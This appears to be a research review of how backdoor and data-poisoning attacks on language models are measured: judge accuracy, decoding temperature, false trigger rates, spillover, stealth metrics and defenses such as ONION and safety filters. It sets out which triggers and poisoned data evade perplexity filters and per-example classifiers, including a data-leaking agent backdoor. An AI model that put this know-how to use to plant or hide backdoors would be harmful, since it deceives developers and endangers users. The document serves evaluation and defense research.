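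A very low observed rate limits how many false alarms there can be. After Kim and Lee's MB-Defense, GPT-4o flagged between 0% and 3.7% of answers, at most 8 of 218. A judge with a specificity of 85% would have flagged about 33 even if none contained the payload, so GPT-4o's specificity on these answers must have been higher. GPT-4o could still have missed any number of rude answers. It clearly detected blatant rudeness, since it flagged most answers from several of the undefended models, but any rudeness that survives a defense may be milder and easier to miss.

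GPT-4o flagged at most 1.4% of the clean-trained controls' answers as rude, so false alarms were rare for that payload. It flagged between 0.9% and 33% of their answers as unjustified refusals. The highest rate came from Llama-2-7B when the trigger was a sentence structure. Rewriting a question to fit that structure can remove the question, as in the paper's own example, where a question about a car's average speed becomes a statement. Some of the flagged answers may therefore have been reasonable requests for clarification. After the defense, the rate in this setting was 1.8%, far below the control's, so the defended model did not return to clean behavior.

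An answer without the payload can also still be a bad answer. In one test on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, a version of MB-Defense reduced rude answers to zero for the sentence-structure trigger, but only 58.7% of the triggered answers followed the instruction correctly, compared with 69.3% of answers without the trigger. Scoring only rudeness would miss this difference, since even an answer made of random words would pass.

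### Checking the judge against people

Human rating is the usual standard for checking the other methods. It is slow, and Kim and Lee also call it subjective, but it can still be used on a sample of answers to validate a judge. At least two people should label each answer by the same rubric, without knowing which model wrote it or the judge's verdict. If they often disagree with each other, the rubric should be revised before their disagreements with the judge are counted as the judge's errors.

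The sample should come from the experiment itself, including the poisoned, control and defended models, because a judge's accuracy on one kind of text may not carry over to another. Fraser and colleagues took their 440 requests and their judge from the safety benchmark SORRY-Bench, where the judge was trained on 2,640 human-labeled answers. They then ran a compressed version of the judge on answers from their own fine-tuned models, so the earlier kappa is only indirect evidence of its accuracy there. They also cite Beyer and colleagues (2025), who show that different judges can reach different verdicts on the same text.

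Researchers can find the true rate without the correction formula by having people check separate samples of flagged and unflagged answers. In the example above, the judge flagged 300 of 1,000 answers. If people find the payload in 60% of the flagged answers they check and 2.9% of the unflagged ones, the true rate is 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.029, or about 20%. When a defense leaves only eight flagged answers, researchers can read all eight and should spend most of their effort on the unflagged answers, where any missed payloads would be.

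### Temperature and output length

The same model can pass or fail depending on how the experimenter generates its answers. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1, they have about 99% and 1% at 0.5, and about 68% and 32% at 3. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

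Greedy decoding makes a test easier to repeat but can miss a payload that is likely but not the model's most likely answer. If a model shows the payload in 20% of random samples, a greedy test may never reveal it, yet a user who tries ten times has an 89% chance of seeing it at least once. In Fraser and colleagues' table, the same model produced both the scolding refusal and the attack on the students from the same prompt at a temperature of 0.7.

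The effect of temperature on the overall rate varies. Fraser and colleagues found that their fine-tuned Llama models fulfilled more unsafe requests on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, while the Mistral models showed no clear difference. For inserted names and years, Sun and colleagues measured an average ASR of 38.4% with greedy decoding and 38.9% with sampling at 0.7. Fraser and colleagues recommend testing safety at every setting available to users, which seems right for attacks too.

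An extreme temperature can also make a defense look better than it is. Li and colleagues searched temperatures from 0 to 3 for the one that best suppressed each backdoor. For the refusal payload they chose 3, and the average ASR fell from 84% to 18%. Sampling that random can garble text in general, including a stock refusal. Their check on text quality could not have revealed this, because the perplexities they report are identical to those without the defense. For jailbreaking they chose 0.5, and the ASR was 83.6%. Their defense results list the undefended rate as 96.1%, but that average and all five figures behind it match their main results for a different task, sentiment misclassification. The main results for jailbreaking give 84.2%, which would mean changing the temperature achieved almost nothing.

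Longer answers are also more likely to contain the target word by chance and be counted as successes. If the word makes up one in every thousand words of ordinary text, and its appearances are independent, it will appear by chance in about 10% of 100-word answers and 63% of 1,000-word answers. Subtracting these chance matches requires a control with answers of the same length.

Cutting answers short causes the opposite error. In *PoisonForge*, models trained on poisoned answers with the target in the last fifth tended to produce it late too, on average 54% to 70% of the way through. A test limited to the first half of each answer would miss many of these successes. Longer answers also made the attack harder. With one mention per poisoned example, the average ASR fell from 33.7% for 100-word answers to 11.4% for 1,000-word answers. Placing the target in the first fifth of the long training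 answers raised one model's ASR from 13.2% to 45.6% when the target was a year and from 15.4% to 55.6% when it was a country. Two studies of the same payload may therefore report very different rates because their answers differ in length and in where the poison appears.

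## Behavior when the trigger is absent

An attacker who plants a backdoor usually wants the model to seem normal when the trigger is absent. Papers often report this as a single "clean performance" figure, which can refer to any of three properties. Utility is the model's performance on ordinary tasks. False activation is when the payload appears on inputs without the true trigger. Spillover is when it appears on tasks the attacker did not target. A model can do well on one of these properties and badly on another.

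### What the metrics count

The term "clean accuracy" has two meanings. In *ELBA-Bench*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) use it for the share of ordinary inputs that the model classifies correctly, which measures utility. Souly and colleagues use it for the share of untriggered outputs in which the payload does not appear. Under this second definition, their language-switching model could have a clean accuracy of 100% if it answered every untriggered prompt in English, even if all the answers were wrong.

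The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the true trigger that still produce the payload. It depends on whether those inputs are ordinary requests or contain something that resembles the trigger. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally. When both rates are measured on the same near-trigger inputs, they add up to 100%.

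The spillover rate is the share of outputs that contain the payload on tasks the attack does not target. It suits attacks that target a specific task and have no trigger.

None of these definitions includes a clean-trained control. The stealthiness score of Fu and colleagues does:

stealthiness = 1 − | f(no trigger) − f(clean) |

Here f(no trigger) is the share of the poisoned model's untriggered answers that mention the target, and f(clean) is the share for the clean-trained model. The lowest of the 88 scores in the main test of planted names was 83.76%, for Llama-2-13b and "Starbucks", which means the two rates differed by 16.24 points. The poisoned model's rate was almost certainly the higher one, because it could be that much lower only if the clean-trained model mentioned Starbucks in at least 16% of its answers. With the trigger, the poisoned model's rate was 25.22 points above the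 clean-trained model's, so only about 9 of those points depend on the trigger.

A stealthiness score near 100% can also mean that the attack did almost nothing. Yi-1.5-9b had an average stealthiness of 99.43%, but its average attack success was 0.67 points. Fu and colleagues therefore rank models by the product of the two numbers, but the product penalizes poor stealth only weakly. For Llama-2-13b and Starbucks, it would be 21.1, more than twice the effect of the trigger.

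### Why an unchanged MMLU score says little

Many papers use MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to support the claim that poisoned models keep their utility. Sun and colleagues gave it to 12 models that they had poisoned to put the year "1997" into poems. On average, 64.5% of the poems contained the year. The models' MMLU scores differed from those of the originals by at most 1.4 points. Across MMLU and two similar tests, the largest change was a 3.4-point improvement.

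MMLU contains no requests for poems, so a model with this payload should get the same score as a model without it. An unchanged score rules out general damage, such as lost knowledge or an inability to follow the format of a question, but it is no evidence about the payload.

The original model is also as poor a baseline for utility as it is for attack success. Souly and colleagues tested one of their poisoned Llama models, the original, and a model fine-tuned on the same number of examples without poison, using 100 questions per test:

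| Test | Original | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science), correct | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC-Challenge (science), correct | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA (everyday physics), correct | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| XSTest (harmless requests that look harmful), refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

The poisoned model scored 20 points lower on ARC-Easy than the original model, but 25 points higher than the model trained without poison. Souly and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the models' trouble replying with the letter of an option after fine-tuning on only free-form answers. They suggest that the poisoned model kept more of its ability because its training data were more varied. If so, even the comparison with the model trained without poison does not isolate the poison's effect, because the two models' training data also differed in variety.

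In the last row, however, the poisoned model did worse than the control, refusing more harmless requests. Whether poisoning helped or hurt utility therefore depends on which ordinary task a researcher picks.

### When poisoned data raises the score

In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) designed poisoned data to plant a backdoor and also raise the model's score on a public benchmark. A developer might take the higher score as a sign that the dataset is good and decide to use it. They tested two small models on three tasks in five scenarios. Benchmark scores rose in all 30 combinations, and the payload appeared on 82% to 100% of triggered inputs that the models had not seen in training.

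In their MMLU experiments, the trigger was a change in how the answer options are labeled, and the payload was choosing the first option whether or not it was right. The attacker poisoned 5% of the data. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B:

| Attacker controls | Developer trains on | Score before | Score after | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | That training data | 61.3% | 63.6% | 95.8% |
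| Test set | The test questions | 58.7% | 99.0% | 89.4% |
| Test set | Paraphrased test questions | 58.5% | 93.9% | 99.4% |
| Test set | Paraphrases, with close copies removed | 58.5% | 93.4% | 99.4% |
| Both | The training data | 62.8% | 99.2% | 99.2% |

The scores rose for different reasons. In the top row, the benchmark is untouched, and the score rose because the model had 20,000 practice questions. The poison did not help there, since raising its share made the gain smaller.

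In the next three rows, the attacker's answer is marked as correct for 250 of the 5,000 test questions. A backdoored model is scored as right on these questions, which a sound model mostly gets wrong, so here the planted behavior raises the score, but by at most five points. Most of the 40-point jump comes from training on the test questions or their paraphrases.

The benchmark in the bottom row contains no poisoned questions, but the wording of its instruction reveals the position of the correct answer, as it did in training. The model learned this shortcut along with the backdoor.

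A fresh set of ordinary questions would probably expose the inflated scores in the last four rows, because the model could not have memorized the answers or used the shortcut. It would not expose the backdoor, which Wu and colleagues detected with 500 separate questions that contained the trigger and never had the first option as the correct answer. A developer who does not know the trigger could not write those questions.

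The "before" scores come from models with no extra fine-tuning. This baseline can show whether a developer would want to use the data, but it does not isolate the effect of the poison. For a third task, answering harmless questions on sensitive subjects, Wu and colleagues compared against a model fine-tuned on the same number of general examples. That model is not a clean-trained control either, because it never saw the 1,034 helpful answers that accompanied the poison. Wu and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

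### Inputs that resemble the trigger

An ordinary test set contains few inputs that look like the trigger, so a model can pass it and still have a very imprecise backdoor. Liu and colleagues measured false trigger rates on inputs that contained a false trigger. These are two of their attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Attack and task | Clean accuracy | ASR | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBA, tweets | 92.5% | 100% | 99.0% |
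| UBA, tweets | 90.0% | 97.0% | 11.3% |
| CBA, emotions | 71.5% | 99.5% | 33.8% |
| UBA, emotions | 65.3% | 99.0% | 84.0% |

The composite backdoor attack (CBA) scatters several triggers across the prompt. On tweets, the false trigger worked almost as well as the true one, perhaps because the model had learned to react to only part of the combination. The clean accuracy of 92.5% does not reveal this. An attack's precision also varies with the dataset, since UBA was much more precise than CBA on tweets but much less precise on emotions.

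The lower rates are harder to interpret. A classifier sometimes chooses the attacker's label by mistake, and on the emotion task these models misclassified about a third of ordinary inputs. Another attack on the same task had a false trigger rate of 13%. This might be ordinary error, but readers can't tell because Liu and colleagues don't list results for a clean-trained model alongside these figures.

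The fine-tuned model that Souly and colleagues tested on science questions never complied with a harmful request that had no trigger (100% clean accuracy), but it complied with 7% of those that had a wrong trigger (93% near-trigger accuracy). When they poisoned a model late in pretraining, near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat, then recovered quickly as training continued on clean data, while the backdoor faded more slowly. A test right after poisoning would therefore make the backdoor look less precise than it later becomes.

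### Payloads on other tasks

To measure spillover, Sun and colleagues collected 500 outputs from 50 tasks that they had neither poisoned nor used in training, and counted how many contained the planted name or year. The average rate was 0.47%, which supports their description of the attack as confined to its target. However, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B averaged more than 1.3%, and the worst single configuration reached 6.6% (33 of 500 outputs).

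Spillover is easier to interpret next to attack success. Qwen-3-8B produced the payload in 46.5% of outputs on the targeted task and 0.16% elsewhere, a ratio of about 290 to 1. Mistral-7B produced it in 25.9% and 1.33%, a ratio of 19 to 1. Mistral-7B was the hardest model to poison, and its payload was among the least confined to the targeted task.

Sun and colleagues attribute all the spillover to the poison because the models never mentioned the targets on these tasks before fine-tuning. That absence is strong evidence for a name like "Guatemala" but weaker evidence for a common word, because clean fine-tuning alone can introduce one, as it did with "record". The spillover rate also depends on which tasks researchers choose. An attack on poems seems more likely to affect song lyrics than translation, so a low average over 50 varied tasks could hide a high rate on the few that resemble the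 attacked task.

### A million ordinary queries

Small rates become large numbers in a deployed system. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, planted backdoors that make an assistant send stored user information to an attacker. Each trigger was a set of one to five words that could appear anywhere in a query. They tested three models on 5,000 general queries from the Alpaca dataset:

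| Words in trigger | ASR | False activations | Per million ordinary queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3–96.6% | 0.8–1.2% | 8,000–12,000 |
| 2 | 95.8–97.4% | 0.2–0.3% | 2,000–3,000 |
| 3 | 96.7–98.1% | 0.1–0.2% | 1,000–2,000 |
| 5 | 97.9–98.8% | 0.1% | 1,000 |

At a rate of 0.3%, a million ordinary queries produce 3,000 unexpected outputs. Whether that is tolerable depends on the payload. Stray mentions of a country might pass unnoticed at that volume, but 3,000 leaks of personal data would be a serious incident, and each would leave a record in the network traffic. The models' scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, fell by less than 1%, so that test would not have revealed the problem.

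Most appearances of the payload can be accidental. Suppose an attacker who wants to keep a backdoor for private use triggers it 100 times in those million queries and succeeds 97% of the time. The payload then appears 97 times on purpose and about 3,000 times by accident. The accidental appearances can also expose the backdoor to defenders. At this rate of 0.3%, a tester who runs 1,000 ordinary queries has a 95% chance of seeing the payload at least once, but has to recognize it. A test of 500 queries would find nothing about 5% of the time even if the true rate were 0.6%, or 6,000 outputs per million.

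Zhang and Pei found that longer triggers misfire less, while Liu and colleagues found that phrases and sentences misfire more than single words. The findings are compatible because the test inputs differ. An ordinary query is unlikely to contain anything like a five-word combination. But a long trigger has more parts that an attacker or tester can change or leave out, and the model may respond to what remains. Researchers need ordinary queries to find out how a model will behave for the public, and near misses, such as altered or incomplete triggers, to find out what it learned.

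### When the trigger is a common word

Fu and colleagues repeated their attempt to plant mentions of Tesla with different triggers, which they appended to the user's prompt. The right-hand columns show how far the rate without the trigger was from that of the clean-trained model, calculated from the stealthiness scores:

| Trigger | Attack success, Llama-3-8b | Attack success, Qwen-1.5-14b | Gap without trigger, Llama | Gap without trigger, Qwen |
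|---|---|---|---|---|
| "SUDO" | 96.6 | 99.4 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| "energy saving mode" | 93.6 | 99.5 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| "think" | 56.8 | 87.7 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| "please" | 6.7 | 3.4 | 0.25 | 1.36 |

All values are percentage points. The out-of-place triggers worked best and left the smallest gaps, although they may also be the easiest to spot in the training data. "Please" worked least well and left the largest gap. A plausible reason is that the clean training data already contained many polite requests with normal answers, so the model learned to respond normally to the word. For Qwen, the gap of 1.36 points equals 13,600 answers per million, yet the stealthiness score is still 98.64%.

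People write "please" without any prompting from an attacker, so some of the "untriggered" prompts probably contained the trigger. In that case the clean and triggered test sets overlap, and the result depends on what the researchers do about it. The payload rate in ordinary use is

payload rate = p × ASR + (1 − p) × false trigger rate

where p is the share of ordinary queries that happen to contain the true trigger. For a rare string, p is practically zero and only the false trigger rate matters. Suppose instead that 20% of queries contain "please", that the attack succeeds on 90% of them, and that the false trigger rate is 0.1%. The payload then appears in 18.1% of ordinary answers, or 181,000 per million. If the researchers first remove every prompt that contains "please", they measure 0.1% on the same model. That figure is a correct false trigger rate, but it would badly mislead anyone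 who took it for the experience of ordinary users.

Triggers based on meaning have the same problem. In one task, Wu and colleagues poisoned models to refuse harmless questions about preventing self-harm or overdoses. The poisoned Qwen model scored 90.3% when the benchmark left out those subjects, while models trained on the poisoned test data scored 77% to 79% when it included them. Wu and colleagues think the missing questions may explain part of the difference, since every refusal on these subjects lowers the score.

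Fu and colleagues tested dates as triggers by labelling every training prompt with a current year and poisoning only those labelled 2024 or 2025. Llama-3-8b's average helpfulness score was about 63 for the years 2020 to 2023 and 27 for the poisoned years. It was also low for 2026 and 2027, at 28 and 32, although neither year had appeared in training. Under the strict definition of near-trigger accuracy, the 2026 and 2027 results are failures because the model reacted to the wrong years, but an attacker who wanted the model to behave badly after a certain date would count them as successes. Researchers therefore have to state what the true trigger is before they can measure false activation. If the trigger is "any year from 2024 on", a deployed model that receives the date with every query no longer gets any untriggered inputs.

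## Stealth in the training data and the problem of conspicuous triggers

Users may discover a backdoor that activates when it shouldn't, but the developer could catch it earlier by finding the poison in the training data. Papers that call an attack "stealthy" often mean that the developer would miss the poison at this stage, but that depends on how the developer inspects the data.

In Kim and Lee's data, a fifth of the examples paired a sentence about a 3D movie with an insulting answer. A filter based on perplexity might pass them, because the sentence is fluent English. A safety classifier, a model trained to flag harmful text, would probably flag many of the insults. A language model used to review each example might flag the movie sentence as unrelated to the instruction. A person who read 100 random examples would see about 20 poisoned ones. If the attacker had poisoned only 0.1% of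 the data, that person would have less than a 10% chance of seeing one, but the automatic checks would still cover every example.

Whether a poison is stealthy therefore depends on the observer, and a claim of stealth has to name that observer. In *BITE*, Gupta, Yan and Ren (2022) spread the trigger over many ordinary words and define stealth from the viewpoint of a typical developer who reads some of the data. They concede that a more careful developer who checked the distribution of words, or ran a backdoor detector on the finished model, might catch the attack.

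Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, examined whether backdoor triggers stay hidden from both the company that deploys a model and the people who use it. Users never type the rare word "cf" by accident, so they did not discover that trigger, but a perplexity check found it easily. A long sentence about watching a movie with friends at a nearby cinema passed the check, but users could set off the backdoor by writing only part of it. The full sentence made a classifier of movie reviews choose the attacker's label 96% of the time. The fragment "I have watched this movie with my friends", which is the kind of thing reviewers write anyway, did so 94% of the time, compared with 7% for a clean model.

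### Proxies for stealth

Testing every possible observer is impractical, so researchers report proxies for stealth. Perplexity change is the perplexity of the poisoned text minus that of the original. A grammar checker can count the errors the poison adds. Semantic similarity measures how much of the original meaning survives, usually by comparing numerical representations of the two texts. For suspicion ratings, people judge which examples seem suspicious in a mix of poisoned and clean ones. *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (2021) reports the three automatic measures alongside human ratings.

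These proxies can rank the same attacks differently. Gupta and colleagues compared three attacks on movie reviews. The success rates come from classifiers trained with 1% of the data poisoned:

| Trigger | Attack success | Naturalness (automatic) | Suspicion (human) | Similarity (human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biblical style | 17.0% | 0.79 | 0.57 | 2.11 |
| Sentence structure | 30.9% | 0.39 | 0.71 | 1.84 |
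| Many ordinary words (BITE) | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.61 | 2.21 |

An attacker wants a low suspicion score and high scores on the other measures. The Biblical style attack is the stealthiest by naturalness and suspicion, but it preserves less of the original meaning than BITE and succeeds least often.

The sentence-structure trigger does worst on all three measures of stealth, although *Hidden Killer* (2021), the paper that introduced it, claims "much higher invisibility" for it than for inserted words. That description is reasonable for filters that look for odd words, but human readers found this trigger the most suspicious of the three. Gupta and colleagues suggest that long or complicated sentences are hard to force into the required structure.

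Semantic similarity has a different weakness. Adding "cf" to a review leaves its meaning intact, so the score can be nearly perfect even though any attentive reader would notice the word. The measure mostly penalizes rewriting. On news articles, *Backdoor Attacks with Input-unique Triggers in NLP* (2023) reports a similarity of 0.70 for the sentence-structure attack and 0.87 for an attack that generates a different trigger for each input.

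The change in perplexity caused by a trigger depends heavily on the length of the text. Suppose an attacker adds a token with a probability of one in a million to a 20-token text with a perplexity of 30. If the other tokens' probabilities stay the same, perplexity rises to about 49. In a 200-token text with the same initial perplexity, it rises only to about 31.6. An experimenter who reported the average change on long instructions could therefore call the trigger stealthy, even though the token is just as improbable there as in the short text.

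This may help explain a result of Liu and colleagues, who measured stealth by perplexity and semantic similarity together. They found that the stealth of BadNets, which inserts a short fixed trigger, was more stable than that of two attacks with longer triggers. They conclude that neither measure is enough alone. Even the two together could miss an odd word in a long text.

### Footprints inside the model

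A training example that looks ordinary to a reader can still leave traces in the model trained on it. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of ten backdoor attacks on image classifiers in three "spaces". In input space, they measured how much the trigger changes the image. In feature space, they measured how clearly the model's internal representations of triggered images separate from those of normal ones. In parameter space, they measured how far the backdoor depends on a few unusually sensitive or influential parts of the network.

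They ranked 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poison rate by each measure and compared the rankings. A correlation of 1 means two measures give the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Measures within input space agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.69. The average was −0.09 between input and feature space and −0.28 between input and parameter space, so attacks that changed the image less tended, if anything, to leave a larger footprint in the parameters. A different attack had the smallest footprint in each of the three spaces.

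Because a failed attack can also leave a small footprint, Tajalli and colleagues repeated the ranking twice, first excluding attacks that succeeded less than 60% of the time and then those below 80%. The same attacks ranked best in each space, although at the 80% cutoff two of the three winners were each judged on a single configuration.

On one dataset, the Narcissus attack changed test images almost three times as much as it changed the poisoned training images, by a standard measure of pixel distance. Showing that an attack is stealthy in the training data therefore doesn't show that nobody will notice its trigger later.

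These correlations can't be assumed to hold for language models, because text has no direct equivalent of pixel distance and the parameter measures were designed for convolutional networks, which differ from the transformers behind chatbots. Tajalli and colleagues' advice on reporting still applies. They recommend that researchers state where they looked for a footprint, report attack success alongside it, and not treat evading one defense as proof that no footprint exists.

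### ONION and the search for odd words

Qi and colleagues introduced ONION in 2020, and researchers still use it to test backdoors in text. It is meant to remove triggers from the inputs of a deployed model, but a developer could use the same score to screen training data. As *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) explains, ONION deletes each word in turn and computes a suspicion score:

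fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

Here p₀ is the perplexity of the full text, usually under the small language model GPT-2, and pᵢ is the perplexity without word i. In the 20-token example above, deleting the odd token lowers perplexity from 49 to 30, so its score is 19. Deleting an ordinary word changes perplexity much less and may raise it.

Yang and colleagues showed mathematically why this works. For a text of m words and a simple language model based on pairs of adjacent words, they proved that

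perplexity without w ≤ C × [ frequency of w / probability of its neighbors as a pair ]^(1/(m−1)) × (perplexity with w)^(m/(m−1))

where C is close to 1. The right-hand side is small when w is rare, but also when its two neighbors normally stand side by side. A common word dropped into a random position can therefore be conspicuous too. In long texts, the exponent 1/(m−1) weakens the effect, as in the 200-token example.

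Yang and colleagues avoided a fixed cutoff by ranking the words in each text by how low the text's perplexity is after each word is deleted. Their detection success rate is the share of poisoned texts in which the trigger falls within a chosen percentage of top-ranked words. In movie reviews, the trigger "cf" always ranked in the top 10%. Flagging a fixed percentage of words in every text also flags that percentage in clean texts, so a high detection rate does not show that a filter is precise enough to use.

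ONION has much more difficulty detecting a trigger that is a natural sentence, because each word fits its context. *RAP* (2021) reports that ONION worked well against two rare-word attacks but failed against a sentence trigger. In the *Triggerless* paper, ONION stopped rare-word attacks but had almost no effect on an attack that inserted no trigger.

### How rare tokens flatter attacks and defenses

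Many experiments use "cf", "mn", "tq" or an invented word such as "BadMagic" as the trigger. Such triggers make attacks look strong, because models learn them easily and users almost never type them by accident. They also make defenses that search the text for triggers look strong, because these triggers are easy to find.

A statistic that Gupta and colleagues use for both attack and defense makes the connection exact. It measures how strongly a word is associated with the attacker's target label:

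z = (p − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

Here n is the number of training examples that contain the word, p is the share of those examples with the target label, and p₀ is the share of all examples with that label.

Suppose half of 7,000 movie reviews are positive, and an attacker adds one word to 70 of the positive ones. If the word is "cf", which appears in no other reviews, all 70 reviews containing it are positive, and z is 8.4. Suppose the attacker instead adds "just" to the 70 reviews, and 700 others already contain it, half of them positive. Then 420 of the 770 reviews containing "just" are positive, so the word barely predicts the label, and z is only 2.5.

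Gupta and colleagues' defense removes words with a z-score above 3 from the training data. It would remove "cf" but miss "just". Their attack combines many weak associations like that of "just", and the defense lowered its success rate only from 66.2% to 56.7%.

Conspicuous triggers also have higher attack success rates. *Backdoor Attacks with Input-unique Triggers* reports the highest success rate for the rare-word attack and attributes it to the classifier recognizing such words immediately. In Fu and colleagues' test with language models, "SUDO" worked far better than "please".

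The benefit to defenses is visible in Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, who tested ONION on small classifiers. The ranges cover two or three models and, in the first four rows, three datasets:

| Trigger | Success without defense | Success with ONION |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words such as "cf" | 91–100% | 5–30% |
| Sentence about a 3D movie | 89–100% | 8–42% |
| Sentence structure | 55–99% | 22–74% |
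| Biblical style | 96–99% | 29–77% |
| "TikTalk", in texts about mental health | 95–100% | 67–76% |
| "fever", in descriptions of symptoms | 69–96% | 51–73% |

Testing only the first row's trigger would suggest that ONION nearly solves the problem. The last two rows use other datasets and payloads, so the table does not isolate the effect of the trigger. The "fever" result also needs a control model trained on clean data, because fever is a symptom and can legitimately change a diagnosis. "TikTalk" is a fictional social media platform, so the name is conspicuous to anyone who searches for unfamiliar names. It probably escapes ONION more often because it fits naturally in a sentence about social media.

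ONION can even help an attack. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, it raised the success rate of the sentence-structure trigger from 49.9% to 57.0% and lowered the model's ordinary accuracy by 3.7 points.

Results for large language models vary as much. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports that the composite attack CBA succeeded on 26% to 50% of triggered news articles after ONION was applied, depending on the model. Sleeper, an attack whose usual trigger is a line giving the current year, still succeeded every time. ONION scores words one at a time, so it can easily leave most of a phrase like this in place.

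Experimenters still use "cf" as a trigger. Yin, Han and colleagues (2026), for example, planted a backdoor in *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* by editing a model's weights directly, which left no poisoned training data to inspect. ONION, a defense that removes suspicious words from prompts, cut the rate of harmful answers from 53.5% to 14.5%, compared with 1.0% for the model before editing. The researchers acknowledge that their trigger is simple and suggest more natural ones for future work. Until someone tests those, the drop mainly shows how well ONION removes simple triggers.

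### Payloads that a safety filter can see

The answer in a poisoned example can be as conspicuous as the trigger. Many attacks on safety training pair harmful questions with harmful answers. A developer could remove such pairs with an ordinary safety classifier without knowing that a backdoor exists.

Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolf Hidden in Sheep's Conversations*, tested this directly. They fine-tuned models on 500 examples, 10% of them poisoned, with and without first running a safety classifier called DuoGuard. They also tried adding examples of refused harmful requests, equal to 10% of the data. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B complied with harmful test questions, according to GPT-4o:

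| Poison | No filter, no trigger | No filter, trigger | Filter, trigger | Refusals added and no filter, no trigger | Refusals added and no filter, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, "BadMagic" | 70.0% | 75.0% | 16.7% | 5.0% | 61.7% |
| Harmful answers, "Current year: 2024" | 72.5% | 70.0% | 3.3% | 0.8% | 60.0% |
| Harmful answers, "Discussing OpenAI" | 73.3% | 72.5% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 63.3% |
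| Harmless answers, optimized trigger | 11.7% | 79.2% | 86.7% | 0.0% | 81.7% |

A model fine-tuned on clean data complied with 4.2% of the questions without a trigger.

The filter almost completely defeated the attacks with harmful answers. This is little evidence about the triggers, since DuoGuard flagged examples for their content. A study that trained on the same poison without filtering would report about 70% success for an attack that a routine check could stop. However, the filter used a strict threshold, removing any example that DuoGuard gave more than a 5% probability of being unsafe, which might also discard many harmless examples.

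Without added refusals, the models complied almost equally often with and without the trigger, so these attacks had weakened safety training rather than created real backdoors. Adding refusals taught the models to refuse when the trigger was absent, which produced a large gap in compliance. Sanderson and colleagues' data probably produced such a precise backdoor for the same reason, since it included thousands of refusals alongside the poison.

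Kong and colleagues designed the attack in the last row to pass the filter. All of its poisoned examples are harmless questions with harmless answers, so a safety classifier that judges examples one by one has nothing to flag. The model produces harmful content only later, when someone combines the trigger with a harmful question. But the poisoned answers share a fixed form, and every poisoned question contains the same trigger, so a search for repeated text might find the poisoned examples.

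The attack's 86.7% success rate cannot be attributed entirely to the poisoned data. Kong and colleagues optimized the trigger to make a model more compliant even without poisoning, and their main results give no figure for the control on triggered questions.

A payload need not be harmful in any single example. An answer that recommends a brand is unremarkable until the developer notices that many other answers recommend it too. A language-model reviewer would probably notice an insult, but might find nothing wrong with the short, ordinary answers in Draganov and colleagues' poisoned data. Developers who suspect this kind of attack have to compare answers across the dataset as well as read them individually.

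### Who would type the trigger

A trigger also has to reach the deployed model. A rare token suits an attacker who will supply it themselves, either in a prompt or in text the model will process. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a phishing email that contains the trigger for a poisoned email filter.

The trigger "cf" is a poor choice for propaganda or advertising, since nobody adds "cf" when asking a chatbot for advice. One of Afane and colleagues' attacks is more plausible. It makes a medical chatbot recommend a particular provider when a patient mentions vision problems, so patients supply the trigger themselves. Without a defense, the attack succeeded between 31% and 100% of the time across seven small models.

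An experiment with the trigger "cf" can show that a model can learn to promote a clinic on cue, but not that patients would ever see the promotion. To test that, experimenters have to use a trigger that patients type and measure how often it appears in their questions.

### A graded series of triggers

Researchers can measure how much a result owes to a conspicuous trigger by repeating the experiment with a series of triggers, from a rare token to an ordinary phrase to a topic. The payload, the number of poisoned examples, the clean data and the training recipe should stay the same throughout. A possible series is:

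| Trigger | Who would supply it | Checks that might expose it in training data |
|---|---|---|
| Rare token, such as "cf" | The attacker | Perplexity filter, word statistics |
| Out-of-place sentence | The attacker, and sometimes users who write part of it | Search for repeated text, human reader |
| Ordinary phrase, such as "What do you think?" | Many users | Comparison of answers with and without the phrase |
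| Topic, such as eye problems | Anyone who asks about it | Comparison of answers on that topic with a trusted source |

The checks in the last column are hypotheses to test. If a defense stops only the attack in the first row, it probably relies on the token being unusual. If the attack succeeds far less often in the third row than in the first, the headline success rate depended on an easy trigger.

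Each trigger needs its own baseline from a model trained on clean data, because ordinary phrases and topics can change a clean model's answers, as the poetic style did in Shen and colleagues' tests. Evaluations should also report the false trigger rate beside each success rate.

Even when the number of poisoned examples is fixed, triggers can differ in the share of examples containing them that are poisoned. In the earlier example, all 70 reviews containing "cf" were poisoned, but only 9% of those containing "just" were. Researchers should report this share, because otherwise a reader might blame a weak result on the trigger's wording when the cause was clean examples that contradicted the poisoned ones. Removing those clean examples would make the test less realistic, since an attacker who used a common phrase would face them too.

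Few studies include such a series. Fu and colleagues cover part of it by comparing four triggers with the same payload. Gupta and colleagues instead varied naturalness by limiting how many words their attack could change. As they raised the limit, attack success increased and naturalness fell. A curve like this is more useful than one success rate and one stealth score because it shows how much success an attacker would lose by keeping the text natural.

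### The case for rare triggers

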